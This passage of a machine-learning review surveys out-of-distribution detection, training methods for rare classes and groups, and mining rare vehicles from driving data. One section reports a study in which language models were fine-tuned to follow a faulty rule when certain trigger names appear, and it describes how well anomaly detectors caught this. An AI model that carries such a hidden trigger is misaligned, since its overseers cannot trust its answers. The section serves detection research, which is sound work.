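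Combining scores from features and logits doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues summed the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores, which improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage over the separate scores on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was just as inconsistent.

### Larger networks and more data

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large, varied dataset, has helped more than most of these remedies. A network that has learned to tell thousands of things apart is more likely to have features that separate a dog from a cat, whatever its final task.

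Li and colleagues concede that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. In their tests on ImageNet-OOD, the FPR@95 of maximum logit falls from 80% with a ResNet-50 to 45% with ViT-G/14, a much larger vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with DINOv2.

Even with ViT-G/14, the largest of the twelve models tested, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the oracle for every model, and much of that gap again came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues describe the improvement with scale on ImageNet-OOD as extremely slow.

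Some of the gains also come from pretraining on the supposed anomalies. In a comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers usually detected OOD inputs better. However, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD even though their classification accuracy hardly changed. For these models, the benchmark measures whether a network can recognise that a familiar kind of object isn't on its list of labels, which is useful but different from detecting something new.

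### Detectors that compare images with words

The same caution applies to detectors built on vision-language models, which have some of the best published results. The best-known of these models, CLIP, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). CLIP turns an image into a vector z and a phrase such as "a photo of a tiger" into a vector r, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. An engineer can therefore build a classifier from a list of class names without any training images.

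Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe two scores that use these vectors. MCM is the maximum softmax probability with z · r_y/τ in place of the logits, where r_y is the vector for class y and τ is a constant called the temperature. NegLabel adds a long list of words unrelated to the known classes and calculates how much of the total probability the known classes receive:

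S(x) = Σ_known e^(z·r_y/τ) / Σ_(known + added) e^(z·r_y/τ)

Suppose the known classes are "dog" and "cat", and a picture of a fox has a similarity z · r of 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat". With τ = 0.01, MCM is 0.993, so the detector treats the fox as a normal dog. If the added words include "fox", with a similarity of 0.30, NegLabel falls to 0.007 and the detector flags the picture. NegLabel can help even if "fox" isn't on the list, as long as some other added word matches the picture better than "dog" does.

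*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) chooses the added words differently. With ImageNet as the normal data and a large version of CLIP, the change reduced the average FPR@95 from 23.80% to 21.59%. The rates varied widely between test sets. The original NegLabel accepted 1.12% of the iNaturalist pictures as normal but 40.46% of the textures, perhaps because animals and plants have distinctive names and most textures don't.

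Language models can also supply the words, as in EOE, which asks one for the names of possible anomalies. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal model, which can also process the picture, and improved on EOE by less than one percentage point on ImageNet. A method by He and colleagues asks for features that distinguish similar classes, such as a tiger's striped fur, and builds contrasting descriptions, such as a wolf with "no striped fur". It then uses training images to adjust the descriptions' vectors, partly because CLIP's text encoder may not capture the meaning of "no". With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the method's AUROC was 1.06 to 4.41 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's on four OOD collections.

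Hu and colleagues question whether words are good substitutes for images. They prove that the best vector for each class is a weighted sum of image vectors, whereas a text vector usually has a component outside the space the image vectors span. If the component inside that space has length 0.8, the squared distance between the text vector and the best vector is at least 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4, however well someone words the description.

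The proof is about distance, though, and a large distance doesn't necessarily mean poor detection. The part outside the space has a dot product of zero with every image vector in the space, so it affects the scores only by shrinking the similarities for that class.

The method starts with the text vectors and adjusts them as test images arrive. It uses images with high NegLabel scores to update the vectors of the known classes, and images with low scores to update a set of vectors that represent anomalies. It makes no updates from images with scores in between. With ImageNet as the normal data, the method had an FPR@95 of 12.79% and an AUROC of 97.75%. AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from the test images, had an FPR@95 about six percentage points higher.

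Learning from test images probably works best when anomalies are common. If one image in 10,000 is an anomaly and 1% of normal images score low enough to be mistaken for one, at least 99% of the images that shape the anomaly vectors would be normal.

### Foreign inputs and likely errors

Defenders of these detectors can reply that users rarely care where an input came from. Zhang and colleagues want detectors to flag only new classes. They count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the classifier should still call it a dog. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) name failure identification as a promising research direction.

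Label uncertainty is useful for catching errors. Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and asking a person costs $5. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an error exceeds 5%. If a model has a 60% chance of correctly labelling a photograph of a crowded desk, it should flag the photograph for a person to check, even though the photograph is in-distribution. In the tests by Li and colleagues, this would count as a false alarm, although this user needs the photograph flagged.

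The defence doesn't help with confident mistakes. If the car-and-truck network gives a dog a 99% probability of being a truck, the estimated chance of an error is 1%, so the system won't ask anyone. An engineer can use held-out data to check whether answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, but that check covers only cars and trucks.

Detectors also have difficulty ignoring harmless changes. When Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted images to the normal test data, every current approach struggled seriously. Data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, helped both with and without these images, so it looks like a safer first step than outlier exposure, which lowered accuracy under covariate shift.

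### Detecting unfamiliar text

Logit-based scores have also done badly on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on that dataset was 96.3%. The OOD inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia.

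On SNLI, the FPR@95 was between 95.0% and 95.7%, depending on the score, compared with 95% for random scores. On QNLI, the paper's table gives an FPR@95 between 83% and 88%, but the main text gives a figure above 92%.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Only the inputs differ (covariate shift), and there is no need to flag SNLI's captions if the model classifies them correctly. QNLI is a better test because it is a different task, and most QNLI examples still went undetected.

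### Anomalies inside a language model

A language model can also go wrong on text that looks ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore applies anomaly scores to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. It aims to flag answers that the model produces in an unusual way, without specifying in advance what might go wrong.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names from an "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 names from a "Bob" group.

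The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group, so neither an unfamiliar name nor a hard question was enough to identify the Bob cases. In an earlier version with only two names, detection was easier on nearly every task, probably because the detectors were detecting the name itself.

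Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector. Some measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations or compared their local density with that of their neighbours. Others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer and looked for unusual patterns in those contributions. The results depended heavily on the task and the model, as these AUROCs, averaged over detectors, show:

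| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some failures came from the models or tasks rather than the detectors. Llama never learned the faulty rule on a few tasks, so there was nothing to detect. In the populations task, the correct answer was by accident "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even the normal test cases differed sharply from the training cases. The sentiment task had neither problem, but detection there was still close to chance on average.

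Different detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local density had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors that used contributions to the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did slightly better than chance where detectors that used activations did not. Simply combining activations and contributions didn't improve the results.

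The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. For Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the rule was right and 0.790 on those where it was wrong. The detector therefore detected the unusual way of answering, or the context that triggered it, rather than the error. Someone who only wants to catch wrong answers would count many of its alarms as false.

Access to unlabelled test cases raised the best average AUROC over all tasks from 0.852 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.762 to 0.791 for Llama. But a detector that must catch a failure the first time it happens can't have seen such cases beforehand.

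Johnston and colleagues think these methods may be good enough where a miss does little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, a threshold that flags one normal case in 1,000 catches only about 5% of the anomalies if the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width.

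## Experiments comparing training methods for rare classes and groups

Theory is little practical help in training a model to handle rare cases, because the proposed weights for an imbalance ratio of 100 range from 10 to about a million. Researchers have therefore compared methods experimentally for rare classes, such as a species with five photographs, and for rare groups within a class, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

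### Copying, discarding and inventing examples

In a training set of 9,900 legitimate payments and 100 frauds, oversampling balances the classes by showing the model each fraud 99 times per epoch, while undersampling keeps only 100 of the legitimate payments. According to MIT's lecture notes, oversampling often works better than weighting for neural networks. But a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 frauds can memorise their details, such as the shop and the time of day, without learning what frauds have in common. Undersampling avoids this and can work surprisingly well, though in this example it discards 98% of the data.

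SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new rare examples. It picks a rare example x and one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same class, then creates

x_new = x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. From a £200 fraud at 2 a.m. and a £300 fraud at 4 a.m., u = 0.5 gives a £250 fraud at 3 a.m. The method assumes that anything between two frauds is also a fraud. If one thief tests a card with a £5 payment and another spends £900, the point halfway between them may look like ordinary shopping. The MIT notes add that averaging the pixels of two dog pictures is unlikely to produce a picture of a dog, so SMOTE suits some kinds of data much better than others.

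All these methods amplify label errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and 1% of the labels in each class are wrong. The label "fraud" is then attached to 99 real frauds and 99 legitimate payments, so half of the examples that training emphasises are mislabelled. Kimura and Hino list label noise as another use for example weights, but in that case the weights depend on how likely a label is to be wrong. An unusual example should get a high weight if it is rare and a low weight if it is mislabelled, and it may be either. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses both problems together.

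### Losses that emphasise rare or difficult examples

Focal loss reduces the loss on examples that the model already gets right. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the loss is

FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Focal loss with an exponent γ of 2 reduces an example's cross-entropy to 1% of its original value if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and to 81% if the probability is 0.1. A thousand examples at 0.9 have a total cross-entropy of 105, compared with 2.3 for a single example at 0.1. Under focal loss the totals are 1.05 and 1.87, so the one difficult example contributes more to the loss than the thousand easy ones.

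Focal loss does not use class frequencies, so it helps a rare class only if the model predicts that class poorly. It also emphasises mislabelled examples, because a good model gives a wrong label a low probability.

Class-balanced weights, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2019, do use frequencies, but they assume that each new example of a class adds less information than the one before. They replace the number of examples n with an effective number

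E_n = (1 − β^n)/(1 − β)

and weight the class by 1/E_n. With β = 0.999, a class of 10 examples has an effective number of 9.96 and a class of 10,000 has one of 1,000. The rare class therefore gets about 100 times the weight of the common one, where inverse-frequency weights would give it 1,000 times. Setting β to 0 gives equal weights, and as β approaches 1 the weights approach inverse frequency.

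### Overstated risks

Rebalancing can make a model's probabilities badly wrong even when it improves the model's decisions. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a hospital trains a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. This multiplies the predicted odds of disease by 99, so a patient with a real risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of 67%. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would treat everyone whose real risk is above 0.11%.

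AUROC can't reveal this problem, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The hospital would have to check whether about 67% of the patients with a predicted risk of 67% really have the disease. If the model has learned the balanced data accurately, a simple formula recovers the real risk p from the predicted risk q:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

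Here w is the factor by which rebalancing multiplied the odds, which is 99. The same formula applies to weighting, oversampling and undersampling. It is only approximate for SMOTE, which also changes the distribution of features within the rare class.

Focal loss distorts probabilities differently. With unlimited data and an exponent of 2, minimizing the loss turns a real probability of 1% into a prediction of about 15%, but leaves 50% unchanged. A hospital that needs accurate risk estimates is probably better off training on the original frequencies and lowering its decision threshold, as logit adjustment does.

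### Rebalancing only the classifier

Training a whole network on oversampled data lets all its layers overfit to the repeated examples. For rare classes, Kang and colleagues proposed decoupled training, which first trains the network on all the data at its natural frequencies, then freezes the features and rebalances only the last layer. The idea is that features learned from thousands of pictures of common birds also help to recognise rare ones.

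Kang and colleagues' cRT method retrains the last layer with every class equally likely to appear. Their LWS method keeps that layer's existing weights and learns only how much to scale the weights for each class.

The usual test sets have the same number of images per class, even though the training sets don't. *Focal-SAM* (2025) follows the standard practice of splitting the classes into head, medium and tail by their number of training images, and reporting accuracy for each band. *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) collects older results on iNaturalist 2018, a set of photographs with over 8,000 classes of living things. All the networks are ResNet-50s trained from scratch:

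| Method | Epochs | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cRT | 90 + 10 | 69.0% | 66.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| LWS | 90 + 10 | 65.0% | 66.3% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| ALA | 90 | 71.3% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| MiSLAS | 200 + 30 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 71.6% |

LWS is 2.3 percentage points better than cRT on tail classes but 4 points worse on head classes. ALA, which adjusts the logits during training, beats both on head, medium and tail classes. MiSLAS, a later two-stage method, beats ALA on head and medium classes, but it was trained for more than twice as long, which may explain some of its advantage.

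### What pretrained models changed

Recent comparisons mostly fine-tune a large pretrained model such as CLIP. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) gives results for ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with many rare classes:

| Method | Many examples | Medium | Few examples | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning (GLA-ZS) | 70.23% | 68.61% | 68.90% | 69.27% |
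| Fine-tuning with logit adjustment | 80.25% | 76.05% | 71.53% | 77.06% |
| GLA, which combines both kinds of prediction | 79.76% | 76.48% | 74.12% | 77.42% |

Fine-tuning improves accuracy by 10 points on classes with many examples but by less than 3 on classes with few. Most of the high accuracy on rare classes therefore comes from pretraining.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that such scores don't show meaningful progress on learning from rare examples, because CLIP has already seen many pictures of the supposedly rare classes. Tests of CLIP without fine-tuning support this objection, since it scores higher on the tail classes than on the head classes, which would be unlikely if the tail classes had been rare in its training data. In *Unleashing the Power of Vision-Language Models for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Visual Recognition* (2025), a ResNet-50 version of CLIP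 has a mean average precision of 97.0% on the tail classes of VOC-LT and 63.6% on the head classes. On COCO-LT the figures are 68.5% and 35.7%.

The objection's claim that CLIP's training data is balanced is less convincing. OpenAI has not published that data, but when *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* groups the ImageNet classes by how common they seem to be in the pretraining data, GLA's accuracy falls from 88.3% on the most common classes to 65.3% on the rarest. This 23-point gap is about four times the gap between the classes with many and few examples in ImageNet-LT. Some of the rarest classes may simply be harder to recognise, but rarity in the pretraining data probably still matters.

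Pretraining helps less with specialised categories. *SciLT* (2026) found that fine-tuning pretrained models gave large gains on ImageNet-LT and the scene dataset Places365-LT, especially for tail classes. The gains on iNaturalist were marginal, which *SciLT* attributes to the dataset's thousands of similar species. Rare classes remain difficult even on scenes. The fine-tuning method in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* scored 53.8% on the tail classes of Places-LT, 2.9 points more than the next best method.

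### Rare groups and misleading clues

A class can be common and still contain a rare group on which the model fails. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test of this, Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers swap the bird labels in their tables.) A network can get 95% of these images right by looking only at the background. Researchers call this a spurious correlation because the background matches the type of bird in most of the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer.

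Three other datasets are also standard:

- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI asks how two sentences are related. Words such as "never" are a misleading clue that the sentences contradict each other.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the misleading clue is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women.

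The text experiments fine-tune BERT, so their results may not predict how well the same methods work on current language models, which are far larger.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains the model on the group where it is doing worst:

min_θ max_g (average loss on group g)

where θ is the model's parameters. Switching abruptly between groups makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group g a weight q_g that changes gradually. The algorithm repeats two updates:

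1. Multiply q_g by e^(η · loss on g), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Move θ to reduce the loss on examples from group g, with a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 2 and 0.5. If η = 0.1 and each round updates both groups, the weights become 0.54 and 0.46 after one round. If the losses didn't change, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05 after 20 rounds. In practice the model improves on the difficult group, so its loss falls and its weight stops growing.

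Group DRO has the same problem as example weights in an overparameterised network. Once the network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is near zero, which leaves almost nothing to minimise. With standard settings on CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% both with and without group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened the L2 penalty so that the network could no longer fit every training example, group DRO reached 86.7%. The stronger penalty alone didn't help the rare group, since ordinary training with it reached only 37.8%.

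Models can still overfit small groups. In a Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. The added term is about eight times larger for waterbirds on land than for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also cautions that group DRO can overfit small groups and notes that it needs a group label for every training example.

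### Training twice

Labelling the group of every training example takes a lot of work. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced Just Train Twice (JTT), which uses a model's mistakes to find the rare groups instead. Engineers first train an ordinary model briefly, so that it learns the easy clues but can't memorise the exceptions. They then list the training examples it gets wrong and train a second model with those examples repeated many times.

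On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up only 19% of the list, but that was 16 times their share of the training set. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up just 2.2% of the list, about twice its share of the data.

Worst-group accuracy seems to depend on which groups are on the list, but not on which images represent them. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed image for a random one from the same group, it barely changed, from 86.7% to 86.0%. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered it to 80.7%. The backgrounds in this group aren't misleading, but waterbirds in general are less common than landbirds.

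When its settings were tuned on images with group labels, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%. Group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Updating the list during training can reduce accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the list changed every 50 epochs but 77.1% when it changed every 10. A related method, which always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, scored 75.9%. A danger of all such methods is that a perfect first model would put only mislabelled examples on the list.

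### When simple balancing is enough

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether these methods were any better than plain resampling. They gave each method 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset and ran every combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
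|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Undersampling classes | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Oversampling rare classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Oversampling rare groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Undersampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
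| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The last three methods use group labels during training. Among them, group DRO has a statistically significant advantage only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because so few of MultiNLI's examples contain the misleading words. On the other three datasets, undersampling groups has a slightly higher average than group DRO.

On Waterbirds, undersampling keeps only 56 images from each group, or 224 of 4,795. So few images were probably enough because the network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet. Undersampling took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

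When rare groups in Waterbirds are oversampled, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land appears about 21 times per epoch, or about 7,700 times over the study's 360 epochs. In a small artificial problem with 1,200 irrelevant features, Idrissi and colleagues found that oversampling worked only if they stopped training at the right time. Undersampling kept its benefit during long training, and they recommend trying it first.

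Ordinary training scored 79.7% on CelebA in these experiments but only 47.2% in those by Liu and colleagues. The 32-point gap is nearly as large as the whole improvement Liu and colleagues reported for JTT. Careful tuning may therefore matter as much as the choice of method, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. Yet *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) puts Liu and colleagues' 2021 JTT figures in the same table as Idrissi and colleagues' oversampling figures.

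Even simple balancing can do harm, as when undersampling the classes on CivilComments lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 points. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that class balancing is surprisingly effective but that its effects depend on the implementation. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, the 2024 results included large losses from undersampling classes on Waterbirds and from oversampling or weighting them on CelebA and CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues found no such loss from oversampling, perhaps because they selected the best epoch of each run.

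### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On test images where the background didn't match, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%.

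Their method, deep feature reweighting, therefore keeps the trained features and replaces only the last layer. They take equal numbers of examples per group from the validation set, train a new last layer on them, and repeat this ten times with different random selections. Averaging the ten layers uses more of the data than a single selection would. The results are close to those of group DRO, without group labels for the training set:

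| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this using images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. Retraining the last layer let the network identify the vehicle accurately when the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

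Retraining improves accuracy on rare groups but lowers average accuracy, which fell from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Among 100,000 such images, about 850 would show blond men, and the ordinary model would misclassify about 450 of those. Retraining could correct at most those 450, yet total mistakes would rise from 4,700 to 8,700. It therefore reduces total harm only if a mistake on a blond man is at least ten times as harmful as a mistake on anyone else.

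Balancing groups also distorts probabilities more for some people than others. Balancing CelebA multiplies the odds of blond hair by about 48 for men and 3 for women. If a model can distinguish men from women, a real probability of 10% then becomes about 84% for a man and 26% for a woman. The correction formula would need a separate w for each sex.

### Why retraining works

Some earlier experiments found that retraining the last layer helped rare groups even when the retraining data seemed as unbalanced as the original data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Measurements on four datasets didn't support their first hypothesis, that ordinary training squeezes all the features of a class together around the common groups, a problem new data don't have. The features had not collapsed even after three times the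 usual training.

They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinary models with the same balance had a correlation above 0.9. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

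Hidden differences in data balance explained the earlier gains from retraining. On Waterbirds, researchers had retrained the model on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had compared the retrained model with one that oversampling had already made worse.

Hill and colleagues found that weighting the classes during full training on CelebA gave very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining the model's last layer on balanced classes took little compute and raised its worst-group accuracy to that of the best fully trained model.

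### Working without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting retrains a model's last layer without group labels. It weights each retraining example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original model gave to the correct answer, and also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, and before the class-size adjustment, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues argue that the method works because the original model does worst on rare groups, so the weights make the groups more balanced.

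Most methods that train without group labels still need those labels to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found the same weakness in every method they tested. Without group labels in the validation set, average worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points for JTT, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for undersampling groups.

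Tuning can require few labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues used 119 validation images, a tenth of the usual number, but it fell to 76.0% when they used half as many.

Someone also has to know which groups to label. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that identified the hospital. A hospital that doesn't suspect the tokens has no reason to group its X-rays by them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists two methods, GEORGE and ExMap, that use no group labels for training or tuning. GEORGE clusters examples to find groups, so it can find only groups that differ in the features it clusters.

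## Experiments on finding rare cases in existing data

An archive of driving recordings may contain hundreds of flatbed trailers that nobody has labelled. Labelling them would give a model new examples to learn from, whereas resampling only repeats the few labelled ones it already has. The difficulty is finding them without paying people to look through the whole archive.

### Rare, hard and mislabelled examples

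Searching for examples with a high loss can find rare cases, but the loss can also be high for other reasons. The loss on a flatbed trailer may be high because the training data contain few trailers. For a car almost entirely hidden behind a bus, it may be high because the sensor recorded too little of the car. An ordinary car labeled "pedestrian" has a high loss because the label is wrong.

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare examples, where the model is uncertain for lack of data, from hard ones, which are ambiguous in themselves. More labelled data would help the model recognize a rare object such as a trailer, but it wouldn't make a hidden car easier to see.

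Telling rare examples from mislabelled ones is more difficult. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, during training mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. If a dataset contains a single white blackbird with the label "blackbird", nothing else in the data shows whether that label is right, though a person looking at the picture may well know.

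### Mining driving data for rare vehicles

Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, tested their method on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for 10% of the training scenes, hid the rest and then did the following:

1. Train a detector on the labelled scenes to find vehicles in 3D, and run it on the unlabelled ones.
2. For each vehicle it finds, take the detector's internal features and keep only the directions in which they vary most.
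3. Fit a normalising flow to these features and give each vehicle the rareness score r = −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density.
4. Have a person label the vehicle with the highest score in every frame where it appears. Remove all detections that overlap with this track, then repeat until the labelling budget runs out.
5. Label the remaining vehicles automatically and retrain the detector on everything.

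If z is the noise vector into which the flow turns x, the density is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

where the last term corrects for stretching. Unlike the flows trained on pixels, which had failed to flag house numbers, this one correctly gave lower densities to pedestrians and to vehicles from a rainier region. "Rare" here means rare in the features of one particular detector, however.

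Labelling whole tracks saves money because labelling tools follow an object through a scene, so the cost depends on the number of objects, not the number of frames. Removing the overlapping detections also matters, because one odd trailer visible in 100 frames could otherwise take the top 100 places in the ranking.

### Rareness compared with difficulty

The budget was 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those not yet labelled, with the hidden labels standing in for human work. To measure success on rare objects, Jiang and colleagues used vehicles at least 7 metres long, wide or high. The table gives average precision when the detector itself labelled the remaining tracks:

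| Extra tracks with human labels | All vehicles | Large vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.350 |
| Random | 0.873 | 0.355 |
| Hardest for the detector | 0.865 | 0.341 |
| Most disagreement among five detectors | 0.869 | 0.353 |
| Most disagreement, excluding hard objects | 0.886 | 0.478 |
| Highest rareness score | 0.882 | 0.483 |
| Largest predicted size | 0.865 | 0.498 |

Labelling the rarest tracks raised the detector's score on large vehicles from 0.350 to 0.483. Labelling the hardest tracks did not improve that score, even though this method used the hidden labels to find the detector's mistakes.

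The headline gain of 30.97% comes from a different comparison, which combines the rareness score with a filter against hard objects and uses a much stronger automatic labeller for the remaining tracks. With that labeller, mining raised average precision on large vehicles from 0.436 to 0.571, a gain of 13.5 percentage points, or 30.97%. A table in the same paper gives the starting value as 0.419, which would make the gain 36%. The 0.571 can't be compared fairly with the 0.341 for difficulty because the labellers differ.

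The filter keeps only objects that are less than 50 metres away and have more than 200 points from the car's laser scanner. It raised the share of large vehicles from 13.7% to 24.6% among the tracks on which five detectors disagreed. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that rarity and difficulty are different. But large vehicles reflect more laser points than small ones at the same distance, so the filter probably favours them for reasons unrelated to rarity.

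Picking the largest predicted boxes worked slightly better on large vehicles than picking by rareness score. An engineer who already knows which category is causing trouble can search for it. The rareness score is more useful when nobody knows what is missing, and its better result on all vehicles suggests that it also found other useful examples. Jiang and colleagues also mention pedestrians in Halloween costumes as a motivation, but they report accuracy for only one rare group, large vehicles.

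The rarest objects in the whole dataset included a truck's loading ramp, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and a few mislabelled boxes. The score therefore doesn't separate rare examples from mislabelled ones, but in this procedure a person checks each selected object.

Doubling the budget to 6% raised average precision on large vehicles to 0.612, about the same as the 0.602 of a detector trained on every label in the dataset. That detector scored 0.900 on ordinary vehicles, so most of the gap between large and ordinary vehicles remains even when the whole dataset is labelled.

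### Active learning when one class is rare

Mining of this kind is a form of active learning, in which a model repeatedly helps choose the examples that people label next. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. Other rules select for variety. Core-set selection, for example, picks examples unlike those already labeled.

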